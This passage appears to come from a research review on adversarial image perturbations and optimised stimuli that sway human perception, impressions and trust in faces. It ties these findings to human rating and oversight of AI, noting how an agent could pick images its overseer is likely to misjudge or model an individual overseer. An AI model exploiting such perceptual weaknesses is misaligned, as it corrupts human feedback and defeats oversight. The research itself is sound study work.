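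In the experiment, 38 people looked at a cross in the middle of a screen. A picture then appeared there for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten random black-and-white patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds, to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

The time limit had two purposes. It caused some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so that a small increase in errors would be measurable. It also gave the brain less time to use its feedback connections, which the ten networks lacked.

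People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, but any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise. As a control, the researchers therefore turned each perturbation upside down before applying it to the same picture. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and kinds of pattern, but no longer lines up with the picture. Two networks not used in the optimisation misclassified 57% to 89% of the pictures with aligned perturbations, but at most about 1.5% of those with flipped ones.

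| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on original pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In each group, between 63% and 72% of people did worse with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that the aligned perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

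The flipped control rules out general damage to the picture, but not damage to the features people use to recognise the object. A perturbation optimised against "cat" might obscure the cat's ears, while its flipped version might fall on the carpet. People would then make more mistakes with the unflipped version without seeing anything dog-like in it.

To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues included trials in which both answers were wrong. They might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" or towards "cat", and the participant had to choose between the two. Obscuring part of an aeroplane gives no obvious reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so if the perturbation only removed information, people should have chosen the intended class about half the time. In all three groups, they chose it significantly more often than that, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. The budget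 in these trials was slightly larger, at 40 levels.

The bias in these trials was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. This does not establish that thinking for longer protected them, because the picture disappeared after about 63 milliseconds however long they took to respond, and the researchers did not assign anyone to answer quickly or slowly. A picture that happened to look strongly dog-like could have led people to give the intended answer and to give it quickly. Elsayed and colleagues likewise suggest that people were more confident when the perturbation worked.

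### Comparisons without a time limit

These results did not show whether the effect depends on brief exposures and visible changes. Veerabadran and colleagues first repeated the cat-and-dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. This version had no trials in which both answers were wrong, so they acknowledge that the perturbations may have obscured important parts of the animals.

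In their three main experiments, participants instead saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The researchers limited the change to each pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. Even the smallest limit is at least twice the change that made a network label a panda as a gibbon. The researchers optimised the changes against six networks and made them withstand rotation, rescaling and shifting, because online participants have different screens and sit at different distances from them.

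The table uses "cat" as an example, although each experiment tested four classes or pairs of classes. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for how often people chose the picture that the networks predicted.

| Two versions of one photograph | People | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered to look more cat-like or less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object, altered towards "cat", or with the same change mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
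| Another object, altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

Judging which of two cats looks more cat-like is a natural task, but the optimiser may have sharpened one cat and blurred the other, and people may have simply chosen the sharper one. The mirrored perturbation makes the two changes equally strong, but a change that lines up with the photograph may be more or less noticeable than one that doesn't. A further test found that the versions with aligned changes did look more distorted, though people's choices didn't follow the distortion.

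The comparison between "cat" and "truck" deals with both problems. The same two pictures appeared with both questions, in alternating blocks of trials. Someone who always preferred the sharper or more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions and score exactly 50%. People's answers changed with the question. The disadvantage is that it is strange to ask which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and people may have interpreted the question in different ways.

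The bias grew with the budget and was above chance in all three experiments, even with a budget of 2 levels. It was also above chance for every class or pair of classes. All seven researchers from the 2018 study worked on the 2023 one, so a replication by another group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

### Why the bias is small and easy to miss

At 2 levels, people in the cat-and-truck experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the optimiser had not used. Inattention explains little of this difference. Even if people had guessed on a fifth of trials, a measured preference of 56% would correspond to only 57.5% on the rest.

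Veerabadran and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how people and networks learn and process images. People learn from a richer environment and use vision for many purposes besides naming objects. They also perceive depth and separate objects explicitly, and their visual cortex has extensive feedback connections. The explanation is plausible because networks with some of these properties are harder to mislead, but the experiments did not test which differences matter for people.

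A simple model shows why a comparison can reveal an effect that goes unnoticed in ordinary viewing. Suppose that a viewer's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies randomly between looks, with a standard deviation of 1. For a picture of an omelette, suppose the average impression is 4 units below the level at which the viewer would call it a cat, and the perturbation raises that average by 0.2.

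If an experimenter asks whether the omelette is a cat, the perturbation raises the rate of "yes" answers from about 3 to 7 in 100,000, a change too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. If viewers instead see the altered omelette beside an unaltered one and are asked which is more cat-like, everything the two pictures share cancels out, leaving a difference of 0.2 against random variation of √2. Viewers then choose the altered picture 56% of the time.

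Small image changes can bias people's choices without their knowing it. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When participants classified single pictures instead, they made relatively few mistakes, even when pixels were changed by up to 16 levels.

*Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) reports a similar effect with sound. It used recordings of speech from which software had removed the features that a speech recogniser didn't need. The recogniser could still identify the commands, but nobody in earlier research could transcribe them. Lepori and Firestone set easier tasks in five experiments with 100 people each. Listeners could tell the recordings from the same recordings played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase and solve simple sums.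 A test that relies on free description can therefore miss information that still influences a choice.

### The role of shape

Veerabadran and colleagues also examined what the perturbations contain by comparing two types of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture and combine the results into larger patterns. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start. The two types recognised objects about equally well, but the self-attention network relied somewhat more on shape. When pictures combined one object's shape with another's texture, it classified them by shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional network.

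Each type produced perturbations that biased people in a version of the cat-and-truck task. The average preference was 52.5% for self-attention and 51.5% for convolution, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then showed 396 people two versions of the same photograph side by side, one with each kind of perturbation, both aimed at the same class. People chose the self-attention version as more like the target class more often, by an estimated 10 to 13 percentage points.

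The self-attention perturbations also contained more edges, which tended to follow edges already in the photograph. People tended to prefer the perturbation with more edges, but the correlation between the difference in edge strength and preference was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in preference. Shape seems to be one of the cues that people use, but the researchers did not vary edges separately from the rest of the perturbation.

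Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed perturbations in the 2018 pictures that broke up some edges, strengthened others, changed textures and exploited dark areas, where a small change in brightness is easier to see. They also suspected the simulated retina mattered, but the later study found no reliable benefit from it.

If a perturbation adds faint cat-like contours to an omelette, a person who calls it more cat-like than the other omelette may be right. The comparisons show that optimisation can steer a choice, but without a reference judgement they can't show that the choice is wrong. The brief-exposure experiment uses the class of the original photograph as its reference, which works only if the perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) casts doubt on this assumption for common attacks on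 networks, because its participants also misidentified the resulting images. Elsayed and colleagues accept that misleading people with unlimited time would require a better reference than other people's labels.

### Objections from experiments on machine labels

Most of the debate over whether people and networks share these errors concerns a different kind of image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) collected images that networks had misclassified, many of which looked like abstract patterns or television static. In most of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess which label a machine had given each image.

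When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. With 48 labels on the screen, they picked it about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can often anticipate a machine's mistakes. But they pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, so someone who guesses the label correctly has not necessarily misperceived anything. They doubted that people could see the gibbon in the panda picture even if they had to choose between labels.

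Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that the agreement between people and machines on these images was weak and depended on the design of the experiments. Zhou and Firestone had reported that, in two experiments where all 48 labels were available, about 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. By the same calculation, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments chose the machine's label for even half of the images.

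Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels. One image contained a bright orange curve, and a network had labelled it "volcano". If the other three labels were random, participants could choose "volcano" because volcanoes are orange. The researchers therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which share that feature. Over ten such images, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, where chance was 25%.

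The choice of images mattered just as much. For the same ten categories, people's agreement with the networks was well above chance on the images that a separate group had judged most like the category, and below chance on those judged least like it. Agreement was not above chance for any of the newly made static-like images. When the alternatives were similar, people did not choose the networks' label even for images that at least nine of ten networks labelled identically.

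Firestone reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, and eLife published the review with the paper. Firestone objected that agreement stayed above chance in several of the experiments, and that people had hand-picked the competing labels to fit the images. He also pointed out that he and Zhou had only set out to refute an earlier claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable" to people. Dujmović and colleagues replied that their results were compatible with this modest conclusion, but not with a deeper similarity between human and machine vision. Both sides thus accept that people can pick up some of the cues, but disagree about how much that implies.

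The comparisons without a time limit avoid several of these problems. Both pictures come from the same photograph, so its colours and shapes can't favour either answer. The result also doesn't seem to come from a few unusually suggestive pictures, because the bias in the cat-and-truck experiment was spread fairly evenly around its average. Changes of 2 levels also give people little to consciously guess from. The 52% preference at 2 levels shows that very small changes can have some influence, but it doesn't settle the doubt about the panda picture, where the change was even smaller.

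The experiments show that an optimiser can push people towards one of two very different categories, but still not how precisely it can choose the category. The target pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A perturbation towards "cat" might only suggest something furry or rounded, and participants were not shown a perturbation towards "fox" beside it.

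Dujmović and colleagues also stress that the effect in the 2018 experiment was small: human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks confidently gave the wrong answer. The later experiments confirm that the effect on humans is small. This difference is a strong argument against treating these networks as good models of human vision, which is their main concern. It matters less for human ratings, because a superficial cue that changes a rater's choice is enough to win an undeserved rating.

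### Viewing time and the rater's task

Early accounts of this research gave the time limit a larger role than later evidence supports. In slides from September 2018, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. Their example was a picture of a spider. Four of six people called it a snake after a brief look, but none of 13 did in an email survey without a time limit. This was only one picture, shown to very few people, and the researchers chose it because it worked well.

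In the later cat-and-dog task, which had no time limit, the error rate rose by 4.6 percentage points, within the 4 to 9 points estimated for brief exposures. The participants and settings differed, so this doesn't prove that time makes no difference, but it suggests that a time limit doesn't create the effect and mainly makes it easier to detect by lowering overall accuracy. Extra time does prevent most outright misidentification, since people with unlimited time still recognised the animal in about 86% of the altered pictures.

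It is uncertain why this resistance remains. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may correct the first impression. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be vulnerable to other perturbations that an optimiser can't find using networks without feedback. Experiments with the existing perturbations can't settle this, because people would resist them in either case. Adversarially trained networks have since produced much larger changes in what people report.

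Raters see outputs for far longer than 63 milliseconds. The contractors in the early robot and Atari experiments took three to five seconds per pair. The comparisons without a time limit are therefore more relevant evidence, and they also resemble a rater's task. A rater usually has to say which of two outputs for the same request is better. Features the outputs share don't affect that choice, so a small difference can decide it. An overseer who judges from a single screenshot whether the work is finished has a task more like naming the object in a single picture, where changes of up to 16 levels rarely mattered.

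Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% preference between two otherwise equal outputs corresponds to a gap of 0.24 points in their scores. If one output is 2 points better, raters choose it 88% of the time, and a 0.24-point bias towards the worse output would reduce that to 85%. Such a bias would seldom overturn a clear difference in quality. It would matter most between nearly equal outputs, and its effect on training would depend on what happens when a reward model pools many ratings.

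The task only partly resembles rating. Participants had to choose one picture, whereas the rating interface that Leike and colleagues describe also has buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". People who feel their choice is arbitrary would probably press one of these, which would remove most of the bias from the data. Two generated images also usually differ by far more than a faint perturbation, so raters have better reasons to prefer one.

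The main limitation of these experiments is that participants judged only which picture looked more like a cat or a truck, not which was better. Training an image generator against a reward model could unintentionally produce similar perturbations, but the experiments did not test whether these would make people rate an image more highly.

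## Stronger image changes from adversarially trained models

In the Google studies, image changes optimised against ordinary networks shifted people's choices by a few percentage points. Changes of similar size can make most viewers name a different animal if they are optimised against adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately altered pictures.

### How adversarial training works

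Adversarial training repeats two steps. An inner search looks for the worst image change, meaning the one within a fixed budget that most increases the network's error on a training picture. An outer update then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote both steps as one problem:

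minimum over weights of [average over pictures of (maximum error over permitted changes)]

The inner search takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, scales the change back if it exceeds the budget, and repeats. It is not guaranteed to find the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at very similar errors, without extreme outliers, so a much worse change is at least hard to find this way. The protection is still partial, as their best classifier of small colour photographs classified only 46% correctly under the strongest attack.

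Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a simplified task to explain how this training changes what a network relies on. If the task were to tell cats from dogs, one feature, such as muzzle shape, would have a value of +1 or −1 and indicate the right animal 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features would be faint textures, each averaging +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A single texture is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the textures.

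An optimiser that shifts every feature by 0.06 moves the average texture of a cat from +0.03 to −0.03, so a network that relies on texture is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift lowers the value of the muzzle from 1 to 0.94, which is too little to change an answer based on the muzzle. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to use the muzzle instead, with 95% accuracy. To change this network's answer, an optimiser has to change the muzzle, which people also look at.

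Real networks behave much like this. Tsipras and colleagues made much larger changes to photographs than those used in training. Pictures optimised against an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those optimised against adversarially trained networks took on features of another category and often looked like members of it. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes adversarial training as giving a network a "human prior", a preference for features that are meaningful to people.

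More adversarial training does not always increase the resemblance. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that an ideal classifier responds to informative changes, such as those in the animal, and ignores uninformative ones, such as those in the background. Networks with too little adversarial training respond to meaningless noise, while those with too much start to ignore the animal as well.

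### Changing what people report

Adversarially trained networks also guided the image changes that Gaziv and colleagues used to shift activity in monkeys' visual cortex. Two years earlier, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such changes alter what people report. They used photographs from nine categories: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects.

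The researchers compared four versions of one network design. One was trained ordinarily, and the others were trained adversarially with total budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the optimiser computed one change that drove the network away from the right category and eight that each drove it towards one of the other categories.

The experiment was online and had 119 participants. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then nine labelled buttons, and had no time limit to answer. The researchers used pictures of circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for this.

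With a total budget of 30 and the network trained at 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Their error rate was only 11.6% on unaltered photographs and 13.4% on photographs with random noise of up to the same size. People were still less sensitive than a separately trained copy of the network, and needed about twice as large a change to make as many errors.

When the change was optimised towards a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes from the ordinary network didn't make people more likely to choose the target category. Neither did blending the photograph with a random picture from that category, under the same limit on the size of the change.

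The effect of the amount of adversarial training was roughly consistent with Srinivas and colleagues' account. The network trained at 3 was the most efficient guide, the one trained at 10 was slightly less efficient, and the one trained at 1 was much weaker.

In the supplement to the published version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the image changes moved people away from the original category at about the same rate for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. That test used a budget of 20 and only changes without a chosen target, so it doesn't show whether people can still be steered to a particular category when they look for longer. The longest viewing time was also shorter than the few seconds that raters took in the early robot experiments.

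The method also worked on pictures unlike those the network had learned from. In tests by Gaziv and colleagues, people chose the target category 51% of the time for pictures of the same nine categories from a different source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The figure for noise overstates how convincing the images were. The results were often unconvincing for some categories, but people had to choose one of the nine whatever they saw, and a faint hint of a bird is enough to make them choose "bird" when the rest of the picture is static.

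### Whether the changes are small

The pictures had 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over these, a total budget of 30 allows a change of

30 ÷ √150,528 = 0.077 per value

On the usual 0 to 255 scale, this is about 20 levels. People can see a change of this size, particularly in a smooth area such as the sky.

An optimiser can also concentrate the budget in one part of the image. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by a total of about 130. Since squared changes add up, a budget of 30 covers (30/130)² = 5% of that squared difference. That is enough to replace a square of about 52 by 52 pixels with the same part of another photograph, which could include an animal in the distance.

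In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with two photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a total change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22. Random noise of the same size left both animals easy to recognise. Tsipras and colleagues used changes of up to 40 on the nine categories that Gaziv and colleagues later used, and said that changes of this size could alter what a picture shows.

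| Total change | Average change per value (of 255 levels) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Training budget of the most efficient network |
| 19 to 22 | 12 to 14 | An animal replaced with a fruit |
| 30 | 20 | Largest budget in the main results on people |
| 40 | 26 | Large enough to change the true category |
| 130 | 85 | Typical difference between two photographs |

Gaziv and colleagues call a change of 30 small because it is well below the typical difference between photographs and because random changes of this size barely affect people. Both statements are true, but neither limits what an optimised change can contain. "Efficient" would be a better word than "small", because the optimiser alters a picture's apparent category with a quarter of the usual pixel difference between two photographs.

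No simple measure of distance would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always places pictures with the same human label closer together than pictures with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture by finding the closest labelled example.

These effects are much stronger than those in the Google studies, and the network that guided the optimiser is a better explanation for this than the size of the change. The Google studies capped the change to each pixel at between 2 and 40 levels, so their higher caps allowed an average change similar to the 20 levels here. Images made with Gaziv and colleagues' ordinary network also failed to steer people under the same cap on the size of the change.

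### Deceived viewers or a different picture

Suppose the optimiser alters a photograph of a frog until most people call it a dog. Whether they are wrong depends on the question they are answering. A rater may be right to approve the picture as a dog if an image generator produced it for a user who asked for one. But if the picture came from a wildlife camera and an overseer wants to know which animal walked past, "dog" is the wrong answer.

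In the second case, the overseer may have perceived the picture correctly, but the picture is false evidence, like the photograph of a diamond that the thief held in front of the camera. This case counts as perceptual exploitation in the strict sense only if the overseer misperceives the picture, for example by overlooking a frog that is still visible.

The original photograph's label can't distinguish these possibilities, because it describes the photograph before it was altered. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified 2,629 altered pictures that had misled the team's best network. The researchers concluded that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, and the rest showed no clear object.

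The researchers call the first group "deceptive", but they also call the pictures invalid and recommend removing them from the test. The same picture can therefore be read either as evidence that people can be fooled or as a picture with an outdated label. The percentages are rough because they come from only three people, all from the team, but a larger group would not resolve this ambiguity.

Another possible reference judgement is the label people give after an unhurried look, which Tramèr and colleagues used for handwritten digits. One of them edited 50 digits by hand, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 of the full range, and 40 people then labelled digits from the experiment. For 88% of the hand-edited digits, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer on most digits under changes of up to this size, and it matched the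 human labels on only 12% of the edited digits, for example still labelling a digit as a 3 after it had been changed into a 5.

A majority vote works for digits because a written 5 is whatever readers take to be a 5. It can't reveal an error that everyone makes, such as thinking the hovering robot hand is grasping the object, because it defines the majority answer as correct.

A better test would check people's answers against an independent fact and give them a second look. An experimenter could show people the altered frog briefly, then enlarge it, remove the time limit and ask them to describe it in their own words. If people who first answered "dog" now describe a frog with strange fur, they made a perceptual error the first time. If they still describe a dog, the picture has probably become a picture of a dog, and they can only be wrong about where it came from. Gaziv and colleagues'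 results at 800 milliseconds suggest that many people would not go back to the image's original category, but none of the nine buttons let participants report an altered frog.

### Using the same method to help people learn

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) reversed the method to make pictures easier to recognise, optimising them to raise an adversarially trained network's score for the correct category. In one experiment, 62 people saw pictures of animals from 16 categories for 17 milliseconds each. They recognised 75% of the original pictures and 84% of the optimised versions with a total change of 20. Three ordinary photo-enhancement methods had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures by averages of 26 to 106.

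The researchers then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue. Early in training, the L-WISE group saw mostly easy pictures, which the optimiser had enhanced with a budget of 8. The pictures became harder as training went on, and the enhancement shrank to nothing. A control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. Both groups then took a test on new, unaltered pictures.

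On the moth images, the control group scored 47% and the L-WISE group 60%. Chance was 25%, so the L-WISE group's margin above chance was 58% larger. The margin was 72% larger for skin lesions and 33% larger for colon tissue, and training took 20% to 23% less time.

Part of the gain came from choosing easier pictures, so Talbot and colleagues tested enhancement and selection separately. Enhancement alone raised the margin by 47% for moths and 57% for skin lesions. Selection alone raised it by 8% for moths, which could be due to chance, and by 53% for lesions. Using both did not significantly improve accuracy over enhancement alone.

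These results are good evidence that the changes carry real information about the categories. If the changes had only triggered a quirk of vision, they probably would not have helped people classify unaltered pictures later. In pictures of one moth species, the enhancement enlarged the distinctive wing spots, much as Tinbergen's striped rod exaggerated the features that gull chicks peck at.

Strong enhancement also tended to turn pictures of benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs, which show clearly how moles differ from melanoma but hide how much real moles vary. A similar change to a picture of a melanoma would presumably make it look benign, though Talbot and colleagues did not test this.

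The network's score also predicted which unaltered pictures people would misjudge. For a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the network gave the higher score to the correctly judged picture 72% of the time. An agent could therefore use such a network to choose the unaltered picture its overseer is most likely to misjudge.

### Where the networks and people disagree

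*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks categorise images as people do, as success at steering people might suggest. The study looked for pictures that such networks classify differently. It took two of four leading networks and assigned each a different label, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then adjusted 130 settings of an image generator until each network confidently gave the picture its assigned label.

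This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people chose between the two labels for each picture they saw, with no time limit, and every picture received ten answers.

| Compared with a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same networks, on pictures made using other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| Average of 17 further adversarially trained networks | 67.3% |
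| Another participant | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other participants, on the four networks' pictures | 85.0–86.8% |

In the first row, the two networks always disagree, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks must be 50%. None of the four did better than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86%. Ambiguous pictures don't explain the result, because agreement stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten people labelled identically.

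The 17 further networks give a fairer idea of the ordinary gap between networks and people, because the search did not target them. They agreed with people about two thirds of the time, 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. Networks that resisted attacks better were not significantly closer to people. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise found that resistance to attack and similarity to human vision do not always go together.

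These findings are compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' because the two searches had opposite aims. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is the sum of a part that people share and a part that they don't. Optimising an image to raise the score will usually raise both parts, and people respond to the shared one. A search for disagreement favours images in which the unshared part outweighs the shared one. The same network can therefore be a good guide for changing people's answers even if it poorly models where their categories end.

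The two studies also made their images differently. Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within a small distance of its training photographs. Gaziv and colleagues started from a given picture and limited how far they could change it, although their limit was much larger than the one used in training. Reznik and colleagues allowed any image their generator could produce, including strange objects far from any photograph.

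Some of the difference may come from how the networks were trained. All four of Reznik and colleagues' main networks were trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. Gaziv and colleagues mostly used networks trained with a limit on the total change across the image, and found that training with a per-pixel limit gave significantly weaker control over people. Running the search for disagreement on networks trained with a total limit would show how much this matters.

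A network that is right two thirds of the time is a poor substitute for asking a person when the goal is to predict what an overseer will see in an unusual picture. It is more useful for misleading people, because an optimiser can choose the pictures and needs only some of them to work. If the optimiser can also collect human ratings, it can discard the pictures that fail.

The networks did worst on pictures designed to make them disagree. Reznik and colleagues raise the possibility that individual people have similar weaknesses that nobody can yet target directly. Gaziv and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds, since a more accurate model of human vision might find changes that their networks missed.

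## Stimuli optimised for impressions, memory and choices

The altered animal pictures changed which category people named, but raters more often report an impression, such as how natural a voice sounds or how appealing a picture is. Researchers have also optimised stimuli to affect impressions, memory and choices in simple games. Some of the effects are errors, because people gave false answers, while others are only changes in preference, where no answer could have been false.

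### First impressions of faces

In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) modelled how people judge strangers by their faces. They collected over a million ratings from 4,157 people, who judged 1,004 faces on 34 attributes, including age, attractiveness and trustworthiness. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute. The faces were made by StyleGAN2, a network that turns 512 numbers into a realistic portrait. The researchers then used regression to find a weight for each of the 512 numbers, as in the encoding models of brain activity, but with ratings in place of neural responses.

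The researchers changed the impression a face gave by adding a multiple of the weights to the numbers representing the face, then using the generator to produce an image from the result. Raising predicted trustworthiness made faces smile more, and raising predicted smartness sometimes added glasses.

The researchers then recruited a separate sample of 1,000 people for 20 preregistered experiments. Each experiment tested one of ten attributes on 50 generated faces or 50 photographs of real people. Every face appeared in three versions, one with an average predicted rating and the others half a standard deviation above and below it. If ratings follow a bell curve, going from the lowest version to the highest is like moving a face from the 31st percentile to the 69th. Ratings rose with the predicted level in every experiment except the one on how familiar real faces looked. The researchers had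 included familiarity because their model predicted it poorly. In all 20 experiments, the alteration explained at least 22% of the variance in ratings, excluding variance from constant differences between faces or between raters.

Peterson and colleagues found that about 10 combinations of the 512 numbers might account for most of what their models could predict. An optimiser with a good generator therefore needs to learn only a few quantities about its raters.

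Whether a higher rating is a mistake depends on the attribute. Nobody can be wrong about how attractive they find a face. A real person in a photograph has a true age, so altering the photograph to make them look older leads viewers to misjudge their age, though perhaps their answer is reasonable for the picture. Trustworthiness is harder to classify. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, regard most social judgements from faces as either invalid or of unknown validity, and Sutherland and Young (2022) consider impressions of character from faces to have limited accuracy at best. Making a face look more trustworthy thus strengthens an impression that was already a poor guide to character. It causes an error if viewers then believe a false statement by that person, but Peterson and colleagues' participants rated only the face.

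These models predict how the average rater responds. *Face evaluation* argues that understanding complex judgements requires models of individual people, because such judgements depend partly on who is judging. Training on pooled ratings can mainly exploit impressions that raters share, but an agent that worked with the same overseer for months could fit a model to that person.

### Generated faces that seem real

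Generated faces can also make a favourable impression without anyone optimising them for it. StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), learns without human ratings. One network generates pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs. As Nightingale and Farid (2022) explain in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, training continues until the second network can no longer do so.

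Nightingale and Farid collected 400 generated faces and 400 matching real ones. When 315 people judged whether individual faces were real, they were right 48% of the time. Another 219 people were right only 59% of the time, even though they received training, as well as feedback on each picture.

A further 223 people rated trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that the generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average than the real ones, or about 0.3 points if the real faces averaged 4, the midpoint of the scale. More of the real faces were smiling (65.5% against 58.8%), so smiling doesn't explain the difference. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces look more like an average face, which people tend to trust. The advantage may not be general, since *The effects of facial appearance on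 measures of generalized trust* found similar levels of trust across several sets of faces, including an AI-generated set, and only a "low trust" set scored lower.

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed the data on telling real from generated faces and found that people judged generated White faces to be real more often than photographs of actual White people, an effect they call hyperrealism. It did not occur with non-White faces, perhaps because about 69% of the faces in the generator's training data were White. Miller and colleagues repeated the test on the White faces with 124 new participants, all White, and found the effect again. However, an experiment by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found the reverse.

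| Material | People | Generated, judged real | Real, judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| White faces, original data | 315 | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Other faces, original data | 315 | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White faces, Miller and colleagues | 124 | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| Faces, Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 43% | 74% |
| Voices, Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 49% | 56% |

Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model rather than a GAN. Their participants also studied labelled examples first, saw each face for only 2.75 seconds and judged faces from four ethnic groups. Any of these differences could have contributed. Hyperrealism is therefore well supported for one set of White faces from one generator, but it isn't a general property of generated faces.

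Mistaking a generated face for a photograph is a factual error. To find its cause, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the faces on 14 qualities, without mentioning AI. Generated faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and viewers took these qualities as signs of a real person. Software given the average ratings on all 14 qualities classified 94% of the faces correctly. The viewers had thus noticed useful differences but misread what they meant. This is closer to a lack of knowledge than to an optical illusion, although a single viewer doesn't have the averaged impressions of hundreds of people. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues report that 36 people with exceptional ability to recognise faces outperformed a typical sample by 15% at telling generated faces from real ones.

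Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, people who made more errors on generated faces tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.39). In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, confidence was higher for correct answers about faces but was not a useful guide to accuracy for voices. A "can't tell" button would remove few of these errors from rating data, because raters press it only when they feel unsure.

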